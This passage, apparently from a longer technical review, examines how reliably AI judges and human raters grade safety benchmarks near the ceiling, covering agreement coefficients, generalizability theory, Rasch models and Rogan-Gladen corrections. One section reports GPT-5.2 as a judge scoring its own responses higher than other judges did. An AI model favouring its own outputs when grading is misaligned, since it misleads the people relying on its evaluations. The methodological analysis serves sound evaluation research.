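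Gwet assumes instead that raters guess only when they can't decide, and that they guess by tossing a fair coin, so a guess produces a match half the time. Nobody can observe how often a rater guesses, so Gwet approximates it by how evenly the verdicts split, using 4 × q × (1 − q), which is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when one verdict dominates. The chance term in AC1 is half of this value. The approximation makes some sense, because a grader that guessed on more than 2% of the responses would be expected to flag more than 1% of them, so a grader that flags only 1% can't be guessing often.

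Gwet also argues that a low kappa near the ceiling unfairly penalises graders for the material they were given. If each grader is equally accurate on responses that should pass and responses that should fail, and their mistakes are independent, percent agreement depends only on the graders' accuracy. Kappa, however, falls to zero as either kind of response disappears.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2 × q × (1 − q) is the chance that two independent raters with the same flagging rate will disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected *disagreement*. As verdicts become more lopsided, chance agreement becomes more common, yet AC1 subtracts less for it. In their example, two raters each say yes to 90% of cases and disagree as often as those rates allow, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. They also reject Gwet's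 claim that AC1 is less biased than kappa, because Gwet measured the bias against a "true" value that the coin-tossing model itself defines.

The coin-tossing model is a poor fit for safety grading because a careless judge can pass almost everything out of habit rather than guess at random. Two such judges will agree on almost every response, so AC1 will be close to 1 even if they never flag the same one. This happens in Gwet's own table, where the raters chose minus seven times between them and never for the same person. If the minuses were safety failures, a coefficient near zero would be a fair description of the raters' agreement.

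Other proposed replacements have the same weakness. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, which is 0.99 for the two graders in the worked example and would still be 0.98 if they had no flags in common. A prevalence-adjusted kappa known as PABAK, which is twice the percent agreement minus 1, is 0.98 and 0.96 in the same two cases.

Recent work on AI judges has nonetheless moved towards these measures. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately lopsided, and uses raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 as its main evidence of reliability. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a paper on legal document search, prefers AC2, the version of AC1 for rating scales. These measures may be reasonable for checking whether annotators understood a task, but they are a poor guide when the rare verdict matters most.

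Verbal labels add to the confusion. Landis and Koch's widely used scheme calls a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these boundaries were arbitrary. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 on the same diagnoses, so their agreement would be moderate by kappa and substantial by AC1. Vach and Gerke argue against applying the labels to AC1.

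### Which figure bears on a gap

None of these coefficients can show that a gap between two models is real. Agreement on flags comes closest, because near the ceiling the gap depends on the few responses flagged for each model. Kappa is an adequate substitute when the graders flag about equally often. Percent agreement and AC1 mainly reflect the responses that every grader passes.

The table of counts for each model is more useful than any coefficient. In the worked example, both graders flagged 5 responses and at least one grader flagged 15. Even if no failure escaped both graders, the model's failure rate could be between 0.5% and 1.5%, depending on how many of the 10 disputed responses are failures. Two models with identical tables could therefore differ by up to a percentage point in either direction. A person can read the 20 disputed responses from both models in an afternoon, and would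 learn more about a half-point gap from them than from a more precise AC1.

Estimates of how often graders agree on flags are uncertain when there are few flags. If the second grader confirms 5 of the first grader's 10 flags, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying confirmation rate is 19% to 81%.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) shows that a judge can have a respectable kappa and still misestimate the failure rate. Two AI judges and human labellers marked 185 responses to harmful requests. The judges' kappas with the human labels were 0.92 and 0.95 on whether the model had refused, but 0.78 and 0.76 on whether it had complied unsafely. The published counts and kappas imply that the human labellers marked only 15 responses as unsafe. The first judge flagged 20, 14 correctly and 6 wrongly. Its kappa counts as "substantial" agreement, yet it put the failure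 rate at 10.8%, compared with 8.1% from the human labels. Most differences of interest near the ceiling are smaller than that error.

### Why reliability falls as models improve

In this table, two hypothetical graders each detect 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of safe responses, and their mistakes are independent. The model under test gets safer from row to row, while the graders stay the same.

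| True failure rate | Percent agreement | AC1 | Kappa | Agreement on flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 91.9% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 85.7% |
| 5% | 95.4% | 0.95 | 0.61 | 63.9% |
| 1% | 95.9% | 0.96 | 0.27 | 29.5% |
| 0.5% | 96.0% | 0.96 | 0.16 | 18.2% |

Percent agreement and AC1 improve slightly, while kappa and agreement on flags fall sharply. Near the ceiling, most flags are false alarms, and the two graders mostly raise them on different responses. The graders have not become worse, as Gwet argues, though a developer who saw kappa drop from 0.80 to 0.16 between two generations of a model might conclude that they had. The drop in kappa reflects that their flags have become less trustworthy.

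The same thing happens to scores for whole models. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things being scored:

ICC = variance between models ÷ (variance between models + error variance)

Suppose the error in a model's score has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the models' true failure rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the ICC is 100 ÷ 101, or 0.99. If the models improve until that spread is 1 point, the ICC is 0.50. At 0.3 points it is 0.08, although the error has not changed. (In practice, the part of the error due to chance in the models' outputs also shrinks as failures become rare, but differences in grader bias need not.)

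Statisticians call this restriction of range, and it affects human graders too. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders, all scored from 1 to 7. Reviewers for one funder, the Foundation Dam, disagreed least, with scores an average of 0.54 points from the mean for their application. Yet Dam also had the lowest ICC for a single review, 0.18, compared with 0.29 at the Norwegian Cancer Society. Dam's scores had the narrowest spread of the four, so even small disagreements were large relative to the differences between applications. The estimated ICC can even fall to zero. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) describes a demonstration in which this often happens when the data are restricted to proposals of similar quality, even when reliability across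 all proposals is adequate.

Averaging over more graders helps only to a limited extent. Hesselberg and colleagues use the standard Spearman–Brown formula to calculate how many reviewers would raise the ICC of the average score to 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. Dam would need 14 reviewers per application. By the same formula, if one judge has an ICC of 0.08, about 34 judges would be needed. This estimate is valid only if the judges' errors are independent, and AI judges' errors often are not.

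Hesselberg and colleagues chose the average deviation, in points on the original scale, as their main measure of disagreement. A safety benchmark could similarly publish the typical difference between two graders' failure rates for the same model. A 0.6-point difference between graders can be compared directly with a 0.4-point gap between models, whereas an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.08 can be compared with that gap only if the spread between models is also known.

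### Agreement on refusals, disagreement on harm

The largest recent test of whether two judges give models the same scores is an audit of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran 21 such models (their results table lists 22) from families including Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral and Falcon. The prompts came from four English-language benchmarks:

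- ToxiGen, with 250,951 prompts about demographic groups, half of them toxic
- OR-Bench, with 81,014 prompts, nearly all of which only sound harmful and 655 of which are toxic
- BOLD, with 7,201 harmless prompts
- XSTest, with 450 prompts, of which 200 are unsafe

This produced more than 7.1 million responses. Two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, labelled each one as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Both judges were also among the tested models, so each graded some of its own responses.

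The audit uses these labels to compute two scores per model. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, and harmful compliance is the share of toxic prompts to which it gives an unsafe answer. For over-refusal, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.990, and their labels had a kappa of 0.847. For harmful compliance, their scores correlated at only 0.356.

If both judges make independent errors of similar size, the correlation between their scores equals the ICC. A correlation of 0.990 then means a judge's error is about a tenth of the spread between models. At 0.356, the error is about 1.3 times the spread.

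The narrow range of harmful compliance rates probably explains part of this. On ToxiGen, over-refusal ran from 0.6% to 50%, but according to the Llama judge's verdicts, 17 of the 22 listed models complied harmfully with fewer than 0.25% of the toxic prompts. Range can't easily explain all of it, though, because Al Hasan and Biswas compared the judges across all the benchmarks, and harmful compliance on OR-Bench ran from 0% to 29.7%.

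The judges also applied different standards. Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful-compliance rate of 0.11% according to the Llama judge and 1.12% according to the Qwen judge. Across ToxiGen's 125,672 toxic prompts, that is roughly 140 flagged responses versus 1,400, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The two judges nearly agreed on the same model's over-refusal rate, at 8.61% and 8.71%. They disagreed mostly on responses with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning before the answer. The text usually makes clear whether a model has refused, but whether a hedged, half-helpful answer counts as harmful depends on the judge's threshold for harm.

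It is still unclear which judge was right. One of the two researchers inspected 50 XSTest responses on which the judges reportedly disagreed, and sided with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. The 50 responses can't all be disagreements, because a person can side with at most one of two conflicting verdicts, and the counts total 88. The audit also reports a kappa of 1.000 on XSTest, which would mean there were no disagreements to inspect.

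Graders can sometimes disagree about individual responses without changing the overall comparison. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tests models that answer with the help of retrieved documents. Kappas between some of its automated safety judges were only 0.47 and 0.48, yet the broad trends, averaged over many responses, looked similar with each judge. This is reassuring for large effects, but a small gap could depend on the choice of judge because the judges differed by topic. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others did, and more about chemical and radiological weapons. A model whose few lapses concern cyberattacks would therefore look safer with ShieldGemma as the judge.

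### When people disagree about what is safe

All the coefficients above treat disagreement as a defect in the grading, but Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue in *DICES Dataset* that safety judgements depend on people's social and cultural background, and that using a single correct label erases differences that may matter to a model's users. They had 123 people in the United States, from a range of ethnic and age groups, each rate the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and someone trying to provoke it. They removed 19 raters for poor-quality work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation. A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of the detailed questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics or policy violations. Overall, 33% of ratings were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

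A trust-and-safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. Random error alone would not be so one-sided. The chatbot's failure rate is 26 points higher under the expert label than under the majority vote, and adding more raters from the same population would not settle which label to use.

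*Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) builds a set of 43,050 prompts to measure how perceptions of safety vary between groups, but its raters are language models, so it is better evidence about the models than about people. It is doubtful that a model can stand in for a group of people. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of image generators, told an AI judge to rate pictures as a member of a particular group would. The judge's ratings had an average correlation of 0.23 with that group's real ratings, compared with 0.02 when it had no demographic information.

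AI judges also apply their own standards. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Claude Haiku marked most responses in one category as unsafe on the grounds that an AI model should not give any advice in regulated fields. The other judges disagreed. More runs would not settle this disagreement because it is about the rubric.

Some disagreements do come from error, though, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to tell sincere differences of belief from careless rating, badly designed tasks and poor items. This is harder near the ceiling, because one of their signs of careless work was a rater who gave every conversation the same label. If a model fails 0.5% of the time, there is a 61% chance that 100 of its responses contain no failures, and a perfectly attentive rater would then give them all the same label. A better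 test is to ask the same raters to grade some responses again. A rater who reverses a verdict a few weeks later is probably adding noise, while raters who stick to their own verdicts but disagree with each other are more likely to hold different standards.

When raters disagree, reporting the share who objected to each response is more informative than forcing each response into one label. If a panel rates 1,000 responses from each of two models, a majority might call 4 of model X's responses unsafe and 7 of model Y's, which makes X safer by majority vote. But at least a quarter of the same panel might object to 30 of X's responses and 18 of Y's, which makes Y safer if a quarter is enough to count a response as unsafe. Publishing the share of objections for each response, broken down by rater group where the groups are large enough, would let readers see both results. If X stayed ahead at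 every threshold and in every group, disagreement among the raters would be no reason to doubt its lead.

An unstable ranking remains unstable even when the spread is reported. Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement between reviewers is legitimate and even useful, but argue that a process is unreliable if choosing different reviewers would plausibly reverse the decision, whatever the cause of the disagreement. The same holds for a benchmark that ranks X above Y. If the order depends on who does the rating, the benchmark can support only the claim that X is safer by a stated standard.

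## Separating variation due to models, items, graders and repeat runs

Before comparing two graders, a tester can give one grader the same responses again to see whether its verdicts change. Tamba (2026) did this in *Necessary but Not Sufficient* with aisev, a safety-testing tool from the Japan AI Safety Institute that became free open-source software in September 2025 (Japan AISI, 2026).

The tool's code called its AI grader without setting a temperature, the number that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The provider therefore applied its default of 1.0, and verdicts on items near the line between pass and fail flipped between identical runs. On the least stable items, disagreement reached about 50% over 20 runs, which made the verdict nearly random.

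A model's verdicts can change between repeat runs even at temperature 0, although many people assume they can't because the model should always pick the most probable word. Tamba tested this with 690 calls across two providers, three tiers of model and five sampling configurations. Fewer verdicts flipped at temperature 0, but those on one or two of seven borderline items still did, even under a setting that forces the most probable word. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting, so testers who use them as graders can't reduce flips this way.

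Near the ceiling, even a few unstable items can make scores vary enough between runs to matter. If seven items on a 100-item test each have an even chance of being flagged, the score's standard deviation between runs is 1.3 percentage points. With two such items, it is 0.7 points. Tamba's seven items were all borderline, so the study doesn't show how many unstable items a full benchmark contains.

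### What repeat runs can and can't reveal

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also saw their safety judges change votes at temperature 0, which they attribute partly to randomness in the software that runs the models. Noise at temperature 0 is still usually much smaller than at higher temperatures. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of its scores for the same response was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The ranking of the average scores matched the intended ranking equally well at all three temperatures, as we would expect if temperature adds noise but little bias.

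*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) separated the effect of temperature from that of updating the judge. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times each at temperature 0.7. Temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeat runs, depending on the judge. Switching to temperature 0 changed each judge's average score by at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale, whereas replacing a judge with a newer version changed it by 19 to 133 points. A laboratory that fixes the temperature but lets the provider update the judge therefore leaves the larger source of change in average scores uncontrolled.

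Caching can also make judges look more consistent across repeat runs than they are. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the service that passed requests to the judges stored earlier answers, and at first it returned identical copies for 99.8% of the repeats. If this had gone unnoticed, the judges would have appeared to have no noise.

A consistent judge doesn't make a comparison repeatable, because the tested models' responses also vary. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that when its judge graded the same responses repeatedly, the verdicts were unanimous for 98.67% of them. But the researchers also ran the same 200 prompts through the same four trained models twice, with greedy decoding both times. One model's unsafe rate was 3.0 points above the baseline model's in one run and 5.5 points below it in the other. The researchers switched to eight responses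 per prompt for their main analysis. Their code also counted failed calls to the judge as safe verdicts, an error that repeating the evaluation would not reveal.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports how often a tested model flips between complying and refusing. Across 876 prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate was 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1.0.

### Generalizability theory

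Running the same judge repeatedly measures only one source of variation. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for educational tests in 1972, estimates several sources together. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that the theory splits the single error term of older test theory into parts due to raters, test items, occasions and so on.

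Suppose several graders mark every model's response to every item. Four variance components then matter for comparing the models:

- **Model:** how much the models' average scores differ once everything else has averaged out.
- **Model by item:** how much the models differ in which items they fail.
- **Model by grader:** how much the graders differ in which models they treat more strictly, for example because of the models' writing styles.
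- **Residual:** everything left over, including chance variation between runs.

Items that are equally hard for every model drop out of the comparison, as do graders that are equally strict with every model.

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in the measured scores that comes from the models:

coefficient = model ÷ (model + model-by-item ÷ items + model-by-grader ÷ graders + residual ÷ (items × graders))

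It is an intraclass correlation with the error split by source.

Suppose a test near the ceiling, scored from 0 to 1, has variances of 0.00002 for model, 0.004 for model by item, 0.00001 for model by grader and 0.006 for the residual. The models' true scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.45 percentage points, and a grader is typically about 0.32 points harsher or more lenient on a particular model than usual.

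With one grader and 500 items, the three error terms are 0.000008, 0.00001 and 0.000012, which add up to 0.00003. The coefficient is 0.00002 ÷ 0.00005, or 0.40, so most of the variance in the scores is error. The table gives results for other designs. Its last column is the smallest gap between two models that is statistically significant at the 5% level, which is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

| Graders | Items | Error variance | Coefficient | Smallest significant gap |
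|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.0000300 | 0.40 | 1.5 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.0000120 | 0.63 | 0.96 points |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.0000100 | 0.67 | 0.88 points |
| 3 | 500 | 0.0000153 | 0.57 | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 1,667 | 0.0000069 | 0.74 | 0.73 points |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.0000045 | 0.82 | 0.59 points |

With a single grader, adding items can't raise the coefficient above 0.67, because the model-by-grader term doesn't depend on the number of items. A half-point gap would never be significant, however many items were used. Using three graders on 1,667 items takes about as many verdicts as using one grader on 5,000, but it raises the coefficient from 0.63 to 0.74.

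Error bars can hide this limit because people often calculate them by resampling the items, which captures the model-by-item and residual terms but misses the model-by-grader term. In the example with one grader, such error bars are 1.2 times too narrow at 500 items and 2.4 times too narrow at 5,000, so adding items makes the result look more certain than it is. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found the same problem in real data, with intervals 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow.

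*Ask Which, Not How Good* calculated the best use of a fixed number of judge calls and found that running each judge once per item was optimal at every budget. For 120 calls on MT-Bench, a set of general conversation questions, the best design was 30 items, each scored by four judges. The calculation leaves out the cost of producing the responses, and including it would favour more judges and fewer items.

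### How large the grader component is

A test with one judge can't measure how much the judge contributes to variation in scores. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists and calculated a standard reliability coefficient, KR-20, from its verdicts. The coefficient was 0.5223, almost the same as the 0.5231 for error-free verdicts on the same answers, although 4.72% of the judge's verdicts were wrong. With one judge and one prompt, the coefficient mostly reflected the set of answers. To measure the judge's contribution separately, a tester needs several judges, several wordings of the instructions or correct labels.

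Studies with several judges have found that graders account for a large part of the variation, but these studies measure different things. *Ask Which, Not How Good* and *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) compare models, while Sunkavalli compares essays.

| Study | Design | Size of the grader component |
|---|---|---|
| *Ask Which, Not How Good* | 42 to 59 model set-ups, 17 to 42 items per set, 9 judges, 3 runs | Model-by-judge variance is 26% to 67% of model variance, or 8% to 25% with only the six current judges |
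| Zhu and colleagues | 5 models, 80 questions, 10 responses each, 5 judges | The choice of judge explains over 94% of the variance in a model's score from one judge and one response per question |
| Sunkavalli | 977 essays, 12 judges, 3 runs | Judge 16.7% of total variance, judge by essay 14.3%, repeat runs 7.8% |

Much of the 94% figure comes from differences in how strict the judges are, which cancel when the same judge grades every model, so it is less of a problem for leaderboards than it sounds. For example, Gemini 3 Flash gave the five models an average of 8.99 out of 10, while GPT-5.2 gave them 7.55.

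The same scores show the part that doesn't cancel. Averaged over all the judges, GPT-5.2's responses scored 8.72, which is 0.50 above the overall mean of 8.22. The scores it gave as a judge averaged 0.66 below that mean. If the two effects simply added up, GPT-5.2 would have given its own responses about 8.06, but it gave them 8.67. It placed itself 0.47 points ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, while each of the other four judges put Gemini ahead by between 0.11 and 0.19. The model-by-grader component is the variance of the differences between the actual scores and those expected from adding the two effects, after subtracting the variance that chance would produce.

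*Ask Which, Not How Good* estimated that a single judge with unlimited items could reach a coefficient of at most 0.60 to 0.79 across the four item sets. With only the six current judges in the analysis, that limit was 0.80 to 0.93. The higher range is more relevant to a tester today because the full panel included one outdated judge and one deliberately weak one.

Both ranges are too optimistic for comparing leading models. The models were from 2024 or later, and each appeared with three prompts. Treating the model as the thing to measure, rather than each combination of model and prompt, lowered the limit on MT-Bench from 0.60 to 0.40. Among the ten strongest models, differences between set-ups made up only 1.9% to 4.2% of the score variance on three of the four item sets. A single judge would put neighbours in the top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time.

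When rating machine-written summaries, human graders had a larger rater-by-system variance than AI judges. Relative to the differences between the summarising systems, this variance was 0.07 to 0.13 for AI judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers.

Judges in *Ask Which, Not How Good* disagreed much less about which systems were best when they chose the better of two responses instead of scoring each one, and the limit for one judge rose to 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so each pair needs to be judged in both orders.

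These studies show that the component is often too large to ignore, but none of them used pass/fail safety verdicts near the ceiling, so evaluators would have to measure it on their own safety benchmark.

### When a panel of judges helps

The formula divides the model-by-grader variance by the number of judges, which is correct only if their errors about each model are independent. *Ask Which, Not How Good* tested this rule by grouping its judges into teams of two and three. The variance between teams was 0.93 to 1.11 times the predicted value.

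The judges must be different models. Running the same model through a second provider produced only 1.4% to 5.0% as much disagreement as using a different current model, so it added almost no independent information.

Zhu and colleagues propose a way to use a panel of judges without increasing the amount of grading. The judges take turns, so that each one grades an equal share of every model's responses. Each judge's average leniency towards a model then counts equally in the final score, as it would if every judge had graded everything. In their MT-Bench experiment, with five judge calls per question, a randomly chosen single judge picked a different winner from the full panel in 51% of trials. This fell to 27% when all five judges graded one response, and to 20% when they took turns on five responses. The experiment took the full panel's average as the right answer, so it shows only that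 taking turns can approximate the full panel's results with fewer judge calls.

Errors that judges have in common reduce the value of a panel. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of r, then n judges are worth

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The effective number of independent judges cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, however large the panel. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured r by checking judges' choices between two responses against reference labels. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving five small open-weight models two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

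Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they gave only as much information as 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, the correlation was 0.60. The three judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

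Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent but doesn't always make it more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five small ones. On the safety data, the combined panel's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, more often than any other panel's. On a general set of preference questions, it was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies.

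*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found even less independence on a language task where judges decide whether one sentence follows from another. Nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and at the same average correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel on all three datasets. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

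Putting these effective numbers straight into the generalizability formula would be wrong, because they describe errors on individual items, including those that affect both models equally and so cancel. The harmful errors are those the whole panel makes about one model more than another.

Generalizability theory can't detect that case, because it counts a bias common to every judge as a difference between the models. Suppose half of the 0.00002 model variance in the worked example is this kind of bias. With three judges and 5,000 items, the coefficient is still 0.82, but true differences in safety account for only 41% of the variance in the scores. A high coefficient shows only that similar judges would give similar results. On the summaries that people had rated, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation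 with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

Because judges share errors, it is also wrong to count each judge's vote as a separate observation. Hossain and colleagues drew thousands of samples of 100 response pairs, with ten votes on each pair. A test that treated the votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation.

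### Estimating each grader's severity

Averages can mislead when the graders don't all mark the same responses. If a strict judge happens to grade most of model X's responses and a lenient one most of model Y's, X will look less safe. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989, separates the judge's severity from the model's safety. For pass/fail verdicts, it can take the form

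log(chance of a pass ÷ chance of a flag) = model's safety − item's difficulty − grader's severity

Software estimates all three sets of numbers from the verdicts. This works only if the data link the graders, for example through responses that more than one of them graded. For graded scales, the formula has an extra term for the step from each score to the next. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses this version and fits it separately to human and AI judges' ratings of summaries.

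The logarithmic scale is useful near the ceiling. Suppose a lenient judge flags 0.5% of one model's responses and 1.0% of another's. A stricter judge with twice the odds of flagging any response would flag about 1.0% and 2.0%, so the gap would double from 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points. An analysis of the raw percentages would record this increase as model-by-grader variance, as if the stricter judge were biased against the second model. The Rasch model accounts for it with a single severity number for each judge.

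If every judge grades every response, the basic Rasch model ranks the AI models in the same order as their raw totals. It is then mainly useful for showing where a judge's severity varies.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, looked for such departures in nine AI models that rated social media comments for hate speech. The comments came from a dataset with ratings from 11,143 people, so the researchers could compare the models with human raters. All nine models rated comments as hateful more readily than the median person did. They were especially ready to apply the overall label "hate speech", but tended to be more reluctant than people to say that a comment dehumanised its target or called for genocide.

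The researchers then added a term for each combination of AI rater and targeted group. Of these 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant. For example, all nine raters had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims. Reversing the order of the questions also made GPT-OSS 120B roughly half as likely to move its rating up a step towards the hateful end. So even a well-estimated severity applies only to one set of instructions and one mix of content.

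The basic version assumes that a grader is equally severe with every model, which is a serious gap when comparing AI models. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that this assumption may be unrealistic when raters are biased towards particular subjects. To check for this bias, a tester must add a term for each combination of model and grader, as Sachdeva and Boudol did for targeted groups.

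*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a more general framework. It uses Bayesian regression to predict each score from the grader, the tested model and other features such as response length. A term for the combination of grader and model shows whether a grader favours particular models, and one for grader and item shows which items graders disagree on. The regression gives a range of plausible values for each effect. If the whole range for the difference between graders falls within limits the tester has declared negligible, the tester can treat the graders as equivalent. The paper's examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how biased real graders are.

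The framework also has a hierarchical form, in which graders belong to groups such as people and AI judges. This pulls each grader's estimate towards the group's average, most strongly when there is little data on that grader. The institute's open-source HiBayes package includes these models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has taken a similar approach. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses generalized linear mixed models, a closely related kind of regression, to split the variance in benchmark results and estimate how difficult the items are.

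These statistical models still need enough flags to give precise estimates. If a judge flags five of 500 responses from each of two AI models, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their odds of a flag runs from about 0.3 to 3.5. With so few flags, an evaluator could not tell an even-handed judge from one that was twice as severe with one of the AI models.

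## Correcting scores with a human-labelled sample

A tester who knows how often a judge errs can use simple arithmetic to remove the average effect of those errors from a score. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave the formula for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and researchers have recently applied it to AI judges. The correction requires a human-labelled sample, a set of responses that both people and the judge have marked. Near the ceiling, the size of this sample usually limits precision more than the number of judge verdicts does.

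### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The correction rearranges the formula for the flagged rate. With p for the failure rate, D for the detection rate, F for the false-alarm rate and J for D − F,

flagged rate = F + J × p

p = (flagged rate − F) ÷ J

In the earlier example, where D is 90% and F is 2%, a flagged rate of 2.44% gives a corrected failure rate of (2.44% − 2%) ÷ 0.88, or 0.5%.

Near the ceiling, the formula subtracts two almost equal numbers, so a small error in F is large compared with the result. Suppose the 2% comes from 4 false alarms among 200 safe responses. The 95% confidence interval for F then runs from about 0.8% to 5%. The corrected failure rate is 1.9% if F is 0.8%, and an impossible −3% if F is 5%. Replacing negative values with zero gives a range of 0% to 1.9%, so the model might never fail, or it might fail almost four times as often as estimated.

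Epidemiologists also know that a corrected rate can be very imprecise when a test's error rates are estimated from few people. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The estimate of the test's false-alarm rate comes from 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from below zero to almost 10%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks AI recommendations against catalogues, had a similar problem. On a film dataset, three of the four corrected rates were negative because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels.

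In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) criticise COVID-19 surveys that use the correction as if the test's accuracy were known exactly. Rogan and Gladen gave a variance formula for use with estimated error rates, but *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the resulting intervals perform poorly because they rely on a normal approximation.

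### Intervals that include labelling error

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adapts a better interval from veterinary statistics. The paper treats a correct answer as the positive class, so its "specificity" is the detection rate, and one minus its "sensitivity" is the false-alarm rate. With failure as the positive class, the variance of the corrected failure rate is

variance = [f(1 − f) ÷ n + (1 − p)² × F(1 − F) ÷ s + p² × D(1 − D) ÷ b] ÷ J²

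where f is the flagged rate among n judge verdicts, s is the number of safe responses that people labelled, and b is the number of failures they labelled. The first term is uncertainty from the test, and the other two are uncertainty about the judge. To make the interval more reliable with small samples, the method adds one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each labelled group, with a similar adjustment to f and a small shift of the interval's centre.

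Suppose a tester has 10,000 judge verdicts, the 200 labelled safe responses with 4 false alarms, and 50 labelled failures, of which the judge caught 45. The method gives a 95% interval from 0% to about 2.4%, once the negative part is cut off. About 98% of the variance comes from the 200 safe responses, so running the judge on more outputs would barely narrow the interval.

The paper also derives how to divide a labelling budget. For each labelled safe response, the tester should label roughly

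f ÷ (1 − f) × √((1 − D) ÷ F)

failures, which in the example is one failure for every 18 safe responses. This rule uses the flagged rate as a stand-in for the failure rate, and near the ceiling the flagged rate is several times too high. Minimising the variance directly gives one failure for every 93 safe responses. The paper suggests estimating the error rates for this rule from a pilot with ten responses of each kind, but if F is 2%, there is an 82% chance that ten safe responses will contain no false alarms at all.

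In the paper's simulations, a judge caught 70% of wrong answers and wrongly flagged 10% of right ones. Each run had 1,000 test responses and 200 labelled ones. Across most accuracy levels, the 95% intervals based on raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected ones contained it about 95% of the time. On real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two responses, the corrected intervals contained each model's human-voted win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

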